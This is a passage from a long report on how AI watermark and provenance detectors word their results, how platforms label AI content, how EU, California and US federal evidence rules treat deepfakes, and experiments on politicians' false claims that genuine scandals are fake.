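People who can use a verification tool may still not get a graded result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows that the company's service for images and audio returns "detected" or "not_detected" for each signal, with no score or overall verdict, even for professional users.

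Someone also has to choose the cut-off between strong and weak. By the error-cost rule, the right cut-off differs for a picture editor, a platform and a person whose photograph a tool has flagged. At present, the company that made the watermark usually chooses, though it suffers little when the result is wrong for any of them. Microsoft's proposal could work well where one cut-off suits nearly everyone, as one did in the alarm experiment with equal penalties. It is harder to defend where the stakes vary and the company does not publish its error rates.

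### True signals that mislead

An accurate signal can still leave people with a false belief. Young and colleagues describe a genuine photograph with a trivial AI edit. The editing tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. A checker that reads only the watermark reports that the picture is synthetic, AI-generated or modified, and viewers conclude that the event never happened. No one has forged anything, and a higher confidence score would reinforce the false belief because it would correctly reflect strong evidence that AI was involved.

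The strength of this evidence depends on what share of genuine photographs carry an AI mark. If every fabricated picture carries one, the mark multiplies the odds of fabrication by 10 when 10% of genuine photographs also carry one, but only doubles the odds when half do. The share of genuine photographs with a mark is likely to grow, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically and their users may not know it.

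Microsoft's remedy is to show users where a picture was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. This separates cases that a single label combines. As an invented example, suppose AI has altered the main subject in 90% of fabricated pictures and 1% of genuine ones, and has altered only something else in 10% of fabricated pictures and 49% of genuine ones. A label that says "AI" doubles the odds that a picture is fabricated. If users can see the edited region, a change to the main subject multiplies the initial odds by 90, while a change elsewhere divides them by about 5. Describing the edit can therefore be more useful than giving a confidence score.

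Changing a few pixels can remove a weapon from someone's hand, so the size of the edited region is a poor guide to the edit's importance, and the viewer still has to judge the edit. The display also works only if a manifest records the edit, and platforms often discard manifests. Young and colleagues ask platforms to let people download the full record even if the feed shows only a short label.

Google's tools use the watermark itself to give users some information about where it appears in an item. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the company's detection portal can highlight the parts that are more likely to carry the watermark. For a video, the Gemini app might report that it found SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds. Google cautions that this does not mean it found the mark throughout the segment.

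The same problem is harder to fix in text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark attaches only to words its Claude models choose. If Claude corrects just the grammar and punctuation of a person's essay, the changed words may be too few to register. But if a scholar writes a paper in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though the argument is entirely the scholar's own. Anthropic states that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A text watermark also has no equivalent of a thumbnail of the original.

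### How deployed tools word their results

The next table compares the results that several watermark tools can return.

| Tool | If it finds a mark | If it finds none | Middle result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini app | Google AI made or edited all or part of the item | Google AI did not make or edit it, but another AI system may have | Unclear, with a reason |
| Google's public SynthID checker | Watermark detected | Watermark not detected | None |
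| Google's open-source text detector | Watermarked | Not watermarked | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's public checker | An OpenAI tool likely processed the item | No supported signal found, though OpenAI tools may still have processed it | None |
| Anthropic's text detector | Claude may have processed the text | The text may still be AI-generated | None described |

Google gives two common reasons for an unclear result in Gemini. The item may be too simple or abstract to hold a watermark, or the AI edit may have been too small to leave one. These reasons are more useful than a low percentage because the user learns what went wrong. Google is less careful in explaining a missing watermark. On its help page, it treats "not detected" as meaning that Google AI did not create or edit the item, but further down it says the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. By contrast, OpenAI teaches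 journalists in its training material that finding no signal does not prove an image is real.

The open-source text detector dates from 2024. Its operator sets two thresholds to achieve chosen rates of false positives and misses, and anything between them is "uncertain", according to Google's documentation as quoted in Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*.

Suppose, for example, that a green-list detector checks a 200-token text, where chance would make 25% of the tokens green and an intact watermark would make 37.5% green. If the operator accepts mislabeling at most 0.1% of unmarked texts and at most 5% of marked ones, the detector should return "watermarked" at 71 or more green tokens, "not watermarked" at 63 or fewer, and "uncertain" in between. About 21% of marked texts will get "uncertain". At 100 tokens, the thresholds are 40 and 29, and that share rises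 to about 62%. A middle result lets a tool report that a text is too short to judge, but it may become the usual result for short texts. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a similar method for auditing AI providers under EU law, with separate tolerances for false attribution and false exclusion.

Anthropic's wording is more cautious than Google's. The company describes its watermark as a graded measurement that estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved, and confidence rises with the length of the passage. But the help page describes any hit by saying that Claude "may have" processed the text, and calls the result "not fully conclusive". Read literally, "may have been processed by Claude" was true of the text before anyone checked it. The wording is also the same for a long report with an overwhelming signal and a paragraph that barely crossed the threshold.

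The word "may" also covers two different doubts, whether the mark is really there and what Claude did to the text. In an image or other file, a Claude credential means that Claude "may have made or processed the file", according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*. A valid signature leaves almost no doubt that Anthropic's system signed the file, so the only real uncertainty is about Claude's role. A clearer message about text would report the strength of the signal and state separately that it doesn't reveal who did the writing. Readers may also react badly to a vague hedge. In the experiments on official statistics, a sentence admitting that a figure could be wrong reduced trust more than a numerical range did.

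OpenAI has weakened its description of what a detected signal means over successive versions of its help page. In an early version, it told users that if the tool found a signal, the image "was generated by OpenAI tools", and added that errors were rare. In a later one, it said the content was "generated by, or exported from" those tools. By November 2026, it described the content as "likely processed by an OpenAI tool" and warned that a signal does not show how much, if anything, the tool generated. The last version is the most accurate because people can upload their own photographs for editing. But someone who checked the same file twice during the year could conclude that the evidence had weakened, when only the description had changed.

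Besides its main result, OpenAI's developer service reports whether a manifest is trusted, valid, invalid or absent. The main result is "not_detected" both for a photograph with an intact manifest from another company and for one whose manifest someone has damaged. If a developer shows only the main result, users can't tell these cases apart.

A single wording can also hide differences between languages. In OpenAI's tests of its text watermark at a 1% false positive rate, detection ranged from 42.2% of Romanian texts to 69.0% of Spanish ones, before the company strengthened the mark in languages where detection was weaker. If half of the texts checked carried the mark, failing to detect it in a text would lower the probability that it was there to about 24% in Spanish but only to 37% in Romanian. The meaning of a missing mark also depends on location, because ChatGPT adds the mark to text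 only in the EU, whereas Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide. A missing OpenAI mark is therefore no evidence of whether a student in Ohio used ChatGPT to write an essay.

Commercial AI detectors often give a percentage, but what it measures varies by tool. A fact-checker who gets "likely processed" from OpenAI, "may have been processed" from Anthropic and "80%" from Reality Defender has no common scale for comparing them. The OpenAI and Anthropic results also each cover only that company's tools, while the Reality Defender result covers AI in general.

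Sometimes the software that delivers the result is at fault. Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini repeated its first SynthID result for every later file in the same chat. When staff at the fact-checking site Lead Stories asked about an AI-generated photograph and then a real one, Gemini reported that the real one had a watermark. The same happened with video, and when a real file came first, Gemini reported no watermark in the AI-generated files that followed. Google told the site in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem. A confidence score would not have helped, because it would have described the wrong file.

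### How platforms turn signals into labels

Most people never open a checking tool and see only what a platform puts beside a post. Young and colleagues posted one AI-made image with Content Credentials on five platforms to show how the displays vary. LinkedIn read the manifest and automatically showed an icon that opened the record. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the image declared it AI-made.

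A label can therefore rest on a cryptographic record, a watermark or the uploader's word, and viewers often can't tell which. These sources deserve different amounts of trust. An uploader has little reason to falsely label a picture as AI-made, except to discredit it, but a strong reason not to disclose a fake. The Microsoft examples show that platforms reduce different kinds of evidence to similar-looking labels that don't indicate how strong the evidence is. One image can't show how platforms treat other files, however, and the Indicator audits are better evidence of how often AI content gets a label.

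In 2024, Meta labeled some real photographs on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI" when photographers had only retouched them, because editing programs had recorded the use of an AI feature. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. Its software had read the metadata correctly, but the label wrongly described pictures edited with an AI tool as made by AI. The new label avoids that false statement, but viewers have to open it to learn anything about what AI did.

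Young and colleagues expect displays to differ even more in the future. Platforms will have to decide which edits are important, how to show a long editing history and how to treat manifests with a low security level. One platform might show a warning and another might hide the record, so the same photograph could look suspicious on one and unremarkable on the other. They recommend that C2PA develop display standards based on research on users.

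### What the law requires

Legislators in the EU and California have mostly regulated the marks and left companies to decide how to word the results. The main duties and their starting dates are as follows:

| Law | Who must act | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI providers | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them | 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems launched earlier |
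| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers | Embed a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a public detection tool | August 2026 |
| Same | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display standard provenance data, and let users inspect it | January 2027 |
| Same | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks | January 2027 |
| Same | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of embedding provenance data | 1 January 2028, for devices produced for sale in California from then on |

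The California entries follow Young and colleagues' summary of January 2026, when the legislature was still amending the law.

Article 50(2) requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The article exempts AI that only assists with editing. According to a May 2026 study for the European Commission (2026), the law does not define assistance, but standard editing and grammar correction of a person's text might qualify. The scope of this exemption helps determine how much lightly edited human work carries an AI mark.

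Other parts of Article 50 require those who use AI to make deepfakes to tell people that the content is artificial. A similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, though the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that this category does not automatically include ordinary marketing or letters to individual clients. Hidden marks do not satisfy these duties, and OpenAI warns its customers that watermarks do not replace any visible notice the law may require.

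The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they comply with the marking rules. According to Anthropic, it had around 190 signatories in August 2026. The Code exempts very short text and code snippets from watermarking. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their text detectors and say this is consistent with the Code. An early draft leaned towards free tools that return confidence scores, but neither company's public checker displays one.

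From January 2027, California's law will require large platforms to provide an interface that discloses provenance data which "reliably indicates" that AI generated or substantially altered an item, or that a camera captured it. This wording leaves open how reliable a signal must be and how large an alteration must be. A platform could address reliability with a strict cut-off, as Microsoft recommends, or with a label that shows degrees of reliability.

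Young and colleagues worry about a different provision, the duty to detect and make available data that follow any widely adopted standard. Ordinary photo metadata also follows such standards, and anyone can edit it. A platform could then show an old flood picture with a date altered to make it look current. They also object to the California requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. The law requires this only "to the extent technically feasible".

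Accurate caveats on a help page may never reach the people who act on a result. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes this criticism of Anthropic's watermark. It says the company is open about the watermark's limits, but that a professor, an employer or a court will not read the help centre before acting on a detected mark. It adds that Article 50(2) does not require anyone to fix this.

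## How courts handle uncertain authenticity

Courts assess doubtful evidence by comparing degrees of belief with fixed legal thresholds. In an American jury trial, the judge applies some of these thresholds when deciding what the jury may see, and the jury applies another when it reaches a verdict. A graded provenance signal may therefore be strong enough for one decision but too weak for the next. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern the judge's decisions in federal courts and serve as a model for the states.

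### One watermark score at three stages

Suppose a customer slips in a supermarket, sues, and offers a photograph of a puddle in the aisle. The supermarket suspects that AI generated the picture and runs the two-grade watermark detector described earlier. It returns a weak hit, a result about 22 times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one. For simplicity, assume that every fabricated picture carries the mark and no genuine one does. If the other evidence suggests a 10% chance of fabrication, the weak hit raises that chance to 71%.

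The customer must first authenticate the photograph by showing that it is what she says it is. Rule 901 requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find the photograph more likely genuine than not, and doesn't have to agree. The customer's testimony that the aisle looked like this would normally be enough, even though the hit is evidence against authenticity. Capra (2024), a law professor at Fordham, identified the resulting risk that a court might accept a deepfake under the rule's "mild standards".

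The supermarket now wants an expert to tell the jury about the watermark. Under Rule 702, the supermarket must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient data and applies reliable methods reliably. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), rule-makers wrote this standard into the rule in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

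"More likely than not" here describes the reliability of the expert's work, not the chance that the picture is fake. A well-validated detector could meet this standard even if a weak hit raised the chance of a fake from 1% to only 18%, while an unvalidated detector should fail even if it reports 99%.

At the last stage, the jury weighs all the evidence together. In a civil case, the customer must show that her claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The error-cost rule gives one explanation for the difference. If convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold should be well above 50%. Courts do not assign an official percentage to reasonable doubt.

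These standards apply to the whole claim, not to each exhibit. The customer could win on the testimony of other shoppers even if the jury rejected her photograph. But if a prosecution rested on one picture with a 71% chance of being fabricated, the jury should acquit, even though the judge might well have admitted the picture under Rule 901.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has been studying AI since 2023. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, and Capra, its reporter, drafts its proposals. The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would use two steps to raise the authentication standard for some suspected deepfakes.

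The party opposing an item of evidence must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item in whole or in part. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough. If the opponent succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the judge is persuaded, the item goes to the jury, where the opponent can repeat the allegation.

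The second step is the main change. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. Delfino (2025), a law professor who submitted a rival version of the rule, adds that checking metadata may also fail to reveal AI manipulation. In the supermarket case, the customer would need further evidence, such as the original file from her phone or another shopper's picture of the same puddle.

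How much a watermark contributes to the first step depends on what else the judge knows. The starting chance of fabrication must be above about 4% for a weak hit to make fabrication more likely than not. For a strong hit, with a likelihood ratio of 700, it needs to be above only about 0.14%. The draft does not specify how a judge should estimate the starting chance, or whether a detector should report a score or a verdict.

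In September 2026, Capra proposed listing facts that could support the opponent's showing. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, sets out the eight items:

- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in the chain of custody that create an opportunity for tampering
- audio and synchronisation glitches
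- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The list mentions neither watermarks nor detector scores, though it doesn't rule them out. Under its first item, a lawyer could cite the absence of Content Credentials, because their manifest is a form of metadata. Missing metadata is weak evidence of fabrication when the file comes from the web. In the IPTC crawl, 89.3% of news images had no metadata, so if those images were genuine, its absence could multiply the odds of fabrication by at most 1.12. Its absence is more informative when a party claims to offer the original file from a phone that always records a time and place.

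Committee members disagree about how demanding the first step would be. At their May 2026 meeting, Furman suggested that a criminal defendant might satisfy it with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient. If a sworn denial is enough, any defendant willing to lie under oath can easily make the prosecution's task harder. If the rule requires a forensic expert, a party who can't afford one may be unable to challenge evidence that is actually fake.

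Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how an opponent could ever make the required showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra pointed to circumstances such as which device an item came from. A watermark could also help, but only if the forger used a system that adds one.

### How the format could change a ruling

The supermarket's detector could report the same weak hit in different ways. A lenient binary tool counts every hit as "detected", which has a likelihood ratio of 90. A strict one counts only strong hits, so it reports this one as "not detected", which divides the odds of fabrication by about 3. If the customer then produces a valid camera credential, that divides the odds by 4.5, as in the earlier example where some fakes also carried one. The next table shows how a judge who reasoned correctly from each report would rule under the draft.

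| Report | Chance of fabrication | Chance after the credential | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak hit" | 71% | 35% | Admit |
| "Detected" (lenient tool) | 91% | 69% | Exclude |
| "Not detected" (strict tool) | 3% | Not needed | Admit without an inquiry |

Only the graded report leads to the right ruling whether or not the customer has a credential. The lenient tool would lead the court to exclude a photograph that is probably genuine. The strict tool would lead the court to admit it, which is correct here, but the court would also admit it if the customer had no credential, when the chance of fabrication would be 71%.

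This advantage depends on the judge interpreting the grade better than many mock jurors did. The calculation also assumes that the two signals are independent and that the starting chance is 10%, but the parties in a real case would dispute both.

### Draft Rule 707 and machine output without an expert

Instead of calling an expert, the supermarket's manager might upload the photograph to a public checker, print "Watermark detected" and take the page to court. Furman notes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate a printout with a certificate, but an authentic printout can still contain a wrong result.

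The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Of the 59 written comments the committee received by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

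The redraft replaces that phrase with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. The proponent must show that the output will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Ordinarily, this requires an expert to explain how the system produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof, which the draft note says could be convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error. The proponent must also notify the other side in advance.

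The note suggests several questions for the judge, and current provenance tools would struggle with some of them:

| Question in the draft note | How it bears on provenance tools |
|---|---|
| Did anyone validate the system in circumstances similar to the case? | A SynthID text detector tuned on web text wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code |
| Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it? | Google has published no error rates for its public checker, and outsiders can run only a few tests a day in its Gemini app |
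| Do the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it? | OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text detectors |
| Can someone reproduce or audit the output? | Gemini once repeated its first SynthID result for later files in the same chat |

A single error rate would not be enough to validate a graded tool. A judge who heard only the two-grade detector's overall false positive rate would overestimate the reliability of a weak hit. The proponent should therefore show how the tool performed at the grade it reported in the case. The draft's request for validation under similar conditions would let a judge insist on this but does not require it.

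It is also unclear which provenance tools the rule would cover. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A neural network that looks for traces of AI generation easily fits this definition, but a program that counts green tokens or checks a digital signature may not. If Rule 707 does not cover a tool, a proponent could authenticate its output under Rule 901(b)(9) with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", which the committee regards as a significantly lower standard.

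If the judge admits AI output, the opponent may have nobody to cross-examine. The note therefore advises judges to consider telling jurors that machines make mistakes. Such an instruction may only make jurors more sceptical of all AI output, good or bad, just as New Jersey's warning about eyewitnesses made jurors more sceptical of all eyewitness testimony.

### Why the committee held both rules back

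By May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on the deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), at six consecutive meetings, according to its *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026). It still decided not to publish that draft or the redrafted Rule 707 for comment. Rule 707 had changed so much that it needed another round of comments, and members wanted technical experts and trial lawyers to examine it first. The committee held back Rule 901(c) mainly because of a lack of cases.

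A survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, supported waiting. In January 2026, the center asked all federal trial judges whether a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded, 15 (1.6%) said yes, and most of them had seen only one such challenge. The response rate was 45%, so the 1.6% figure could be too high or too low for all federal trial judges if those who had seen a challenge were more or less likely to respond.

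Among judges who had never faced a challenge to authenticity, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one. That requirement resembles the first step of Rule 901(c) and suggests that many judges would screen out baseless claims without a new rule. A narrow majority of the same group still wanted the rules to address deepfakes.

One argument for acting early is that, under current law, a proponent can answer a credible challenge to a video with a witness who recognises the people in it, and the video then goes to the jury. Furman argued that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially persuasive as sound or video. Rule-making is also slow. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

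Opponents answered that judges have always dealt with forgeries and that anyone who presents a fake commits a crime. Shapiro predicted that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to routinely hire experts. She also doubted that judges would enforce the notice requirement against criminal defendants, who do not want to reveal their strategy before trial.

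Members also disagreed about whether judges are better placed than juries to recognise a deepfake. Capra expects judges to improve because they see many cases. According to the survey, few judges have met even one challenge, so this experience will probably come slowly. In the Authentication Illusion study, people with legal training were no better than others at spotting synthetic media. Watching the video more carefully is unlikely to help, so a judge's advantage would have to come from evidence that Rule 901(c) forces the parties to produce, such as original files and expert reports.

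### The October 2026 meeting

The committee opened its next meeting, in Boston on 15 October, with a panel of specialists. Beforehand, the business-aligned group Lawyers for Civil Justice had urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to examine whether either rule was necessary and whether litigants and companies could work with them.

Brinsa, a commentator on AI, reported on a panel that included employees of OpenAI and Meta, academic researchers, a NIST scientist and a forensic expert witness. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal check, and that these systems will improve but never become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people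 cannot tell recent synthetic media from authentic material. Brinsa points out that Anderson and Norder both work on provenance technology.

Some of the coverage, including IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), focused mainly on the companies' warning. But a watermark can be useful in court without being completely reliable. Witnesses are fallible too, and a signal with a known error rate can still show that fabrication is more likely than not. The lack of a universal check mainly weakens negative results, in which no watermark is found.

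The meeting did not end the deadlock. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disputes over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 901, with its low threshold, therefore still governs deepfake claims in federal courts. In May, Furman had expected the extra study to add another year, which would move the earliest possible date for Rule 901(c) to about December 2029.

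### Rulings on alleged deepfakes

Rulings that weigh a watermark, Content Credentials or a detector score appear to be very rare, and accounts of the cases below mention no such evidence. Rulings on alleged deepfakes of any kind are also few, and Mitchell found "staggeringly inconsistent results" among them in a review for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog.

The Iowa Supreme Court decided one of the clearest cases, *State v. Amyda*, on 9 October 2026. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, according to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the video's digital history. The defendant argued that nobody who had witnessed the events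 or made the recording could vouch for it, and that AI can now produce convincing fabrications.

The court upheld the conviction. It held that distinctive details and surrounding circumstances can authenticate a recording, and that the woman's testimony was enough. It also rejected an argument that the video was an unacceptable copy. Iowa's rules generally allow a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and the defence had offered only well-known examples of deepfakes, with no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

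The familiar details, the room and the tattoo, are stronger evidence of who is in the video than of how it was made, because a forger with photographs of both might reproduce them. They met the low threshold for authentication, and the jury then had to consider all the evidence under the much higher criminal standard. Rule 901(c) would probably not have changed the result, because the defendant had nothing specific to offer at the first step.

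Two older federal rulings cited in the committee's draft note also reject general claims that evidence could be fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court overturned the judgment the defendant had won.

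Probability theory supports the distinction these courts drew. How easily people can make fakes affects the starting odds that any exhibit is fake, but doesn't help distinguish a fake exhibit from a genuine one. The court in *Peterson* relied on Rule 403, which lets judges exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice the jury. A judge could use the same rule to stop a lawyer from dwelling on a missing credential, which is almost worthless as evidence while so few images carry one.

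Capra described two rulings that draft Rule 901(c) would have changed. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated, and a dissenting judge objected that proponents would now have to disprove fakery in every case. The draft would require the opponent to produce evidence of fakery first. A federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia accepted witness testimony as authentication of a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Under the draft, the judge would have needed to find the video more likely authentic than not, and such testimony would not ordinarily have been enough.

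When the alleged crime is making a deepfake, the prosecution has to prove that the content is fake. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer, Jaxen Cole, in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove AI origin. The acquittal alone cannot establish that, since jurors may have doubted some other part of the case. But the criminal standard of proof does make such prosecutions hard. A detector result that raised the chance of fabrication to 71% could win a civil case but would leave ample room for reasonable doubt in a criminal one.

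### Canadian guidance

Canada has left its evidence rules unchanged and advised judges on how to apply them. The Canadian Judicial Council's non-binding guidelines are for federally appointed judges, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidelines rely on existing tools, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination.

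The guidelines warn judges against accepting fabricated evidence as genuine and against accepting a false claim that genuine evidence is fake. A judge should not believe a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology to fake it exists, but should not dismiss the claim automatically either. The decision has to rest on the other evidence in the case. This approach is close to the first step of Rule 901(c), but without a separate burden of proof for each side.

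The guidelines refer to two Ontario decisions from 2025, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. The *Medow* court did not dispute that people can make deepfakes or that the tools keep getting better. It still rejected the allegation that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage, because nothing supported it. Like the Iowa court, it distinguished what the technology can do from what the evidence suggested had happened.

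Canadian judges may soon have more chances to apply this advice. Lawyers expect more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026).

### Disputes that never reach a ruling

Reported cases are a poor guide to how often fabricated evidence affects legal disputes. A company may settle because a recording seems damaging, or a defendant may plead guilty after seeing a video, without anyone checking whether the evidence was authentic. The Federal Judicial Center noted that some of the deepfake challenges in its survey never led to a filing or a ruling. The survey also could not count fakes that nobody questioned.

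In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the docket contains no explanation. According to Brinsa, the fabrication was disclosed in open court only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice, and the rules committee learned of it because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established whether generative AI was involved.

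State courts, which the federal survey did not cover, may see more of the problem. A Virginia judge told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. Many people in family disputes have no lawyer, and few could afford an expert to explain a likelihood ratio. They are more likely to bring a printout from a free checker, which currently gives a binary answer and no error rate.

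## Evidence on the liar's dividend

Outside court, a politician can call a recording fake in a short post without having to satisfy a judge, and supporters can repeat the claim without seeing any evidence. Two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018. In a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*, they argued that once people know convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can exploit that knowledge by calling it fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) notes that in a war crimes trial, such a denial can have procedural value even if it doesn't convince the judges.

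The liar's dividend matters for graded signals because a liar can cite the doubt left by any result short of certainty. How serious this risk is depends on how much liars gain from false denials and on whether those denials work by changing what people believe.

### Doubt and loyalty

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two ways a false denial could help a politician, one of which is by creating doubt about the facts. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He did not have to show any particular picture was fake. Schiff and colleagues expected this approach to work best on political independents, who have less reason to take a side.

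A denial can also rally supporters by blaming an enemy. When recordings emerged of an American mayor making derogatory remarks, he called them phony tapes that his opponents had released to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. That gave supporters a reason to ignore the news, and many people seem ready to accept such a reason. In experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, participants were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

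*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the first mechanism, doubt, as a problem in probability. For an unsigned recording that has passed an AI detector,

P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

where π is the fabricated share of all recordings, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, f is the detector's false positive rate and s is the share of fakes it catches. The liar's dividend is one minus this probability. Suppose that 10% of recordings are fakes, nobody signs anything, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings. If it catches 90% of fakes, a liar facing a genuine recording can truthfully point to a 1.1% chance of fabrication. If better generators reduce the catch rate to 50%, the chance rises to 5.3%. The model describes only people who want an accurate answer and know these rates,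 and it leaves out loyalty entirely.

### Five experiments on political scandals

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw a response from the politician that the researchers had invented. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* paraphrases one response as a claim that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation about, and another as a claim that the politician's opponents would say anything to cause harm. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no response, as if the politician had stayed silent.

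Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Two of the experiments compared video clips with transcripts of the same clips. The next table shows how many standard deviations the false claims raised support in those two experiments, compared with when the politician stayed silent.

| Response | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
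|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating doubt | +0.19 | +0.24 | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |
| Rallying supporters | +0.15 | +0.21 | No detectable gain | +0.14 |

Across all four experiments with a comparison group that saw no response, the average gains after text reports were 0.17 for creating doubt and 0.21 for rallying supporters. In the 2021 experiment shown in the table, about 44% of people who read a transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim that the report was misinformation.

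The weaker results for video may mean that people find a recording harder to dismiss than a written report. But the politician also responded differently, denying the story in the text report but making the bolder claim that the video was a deepfake. The 2021 differences between text and video were also only just statistically significant.

Schiff and colleagues could not determine why rallying worked against video in 2022. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people through a different company.

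The two strategies affected much the same people. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, so party loyalty alone can't explain the gain. Creating doubt worked no better on independents than on members of the politician's own party.

The evidence that the claims changed beliefs is mixed. Three experiments found no detectable effect on belief in the scandal. The last experiment asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the remark. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed it, compared with 36% of those who saw the claim that created doubt and 35% of those who saw the one that rallied supporters. People may also have given a politician credit for fighting back without changing their minds about the facts.

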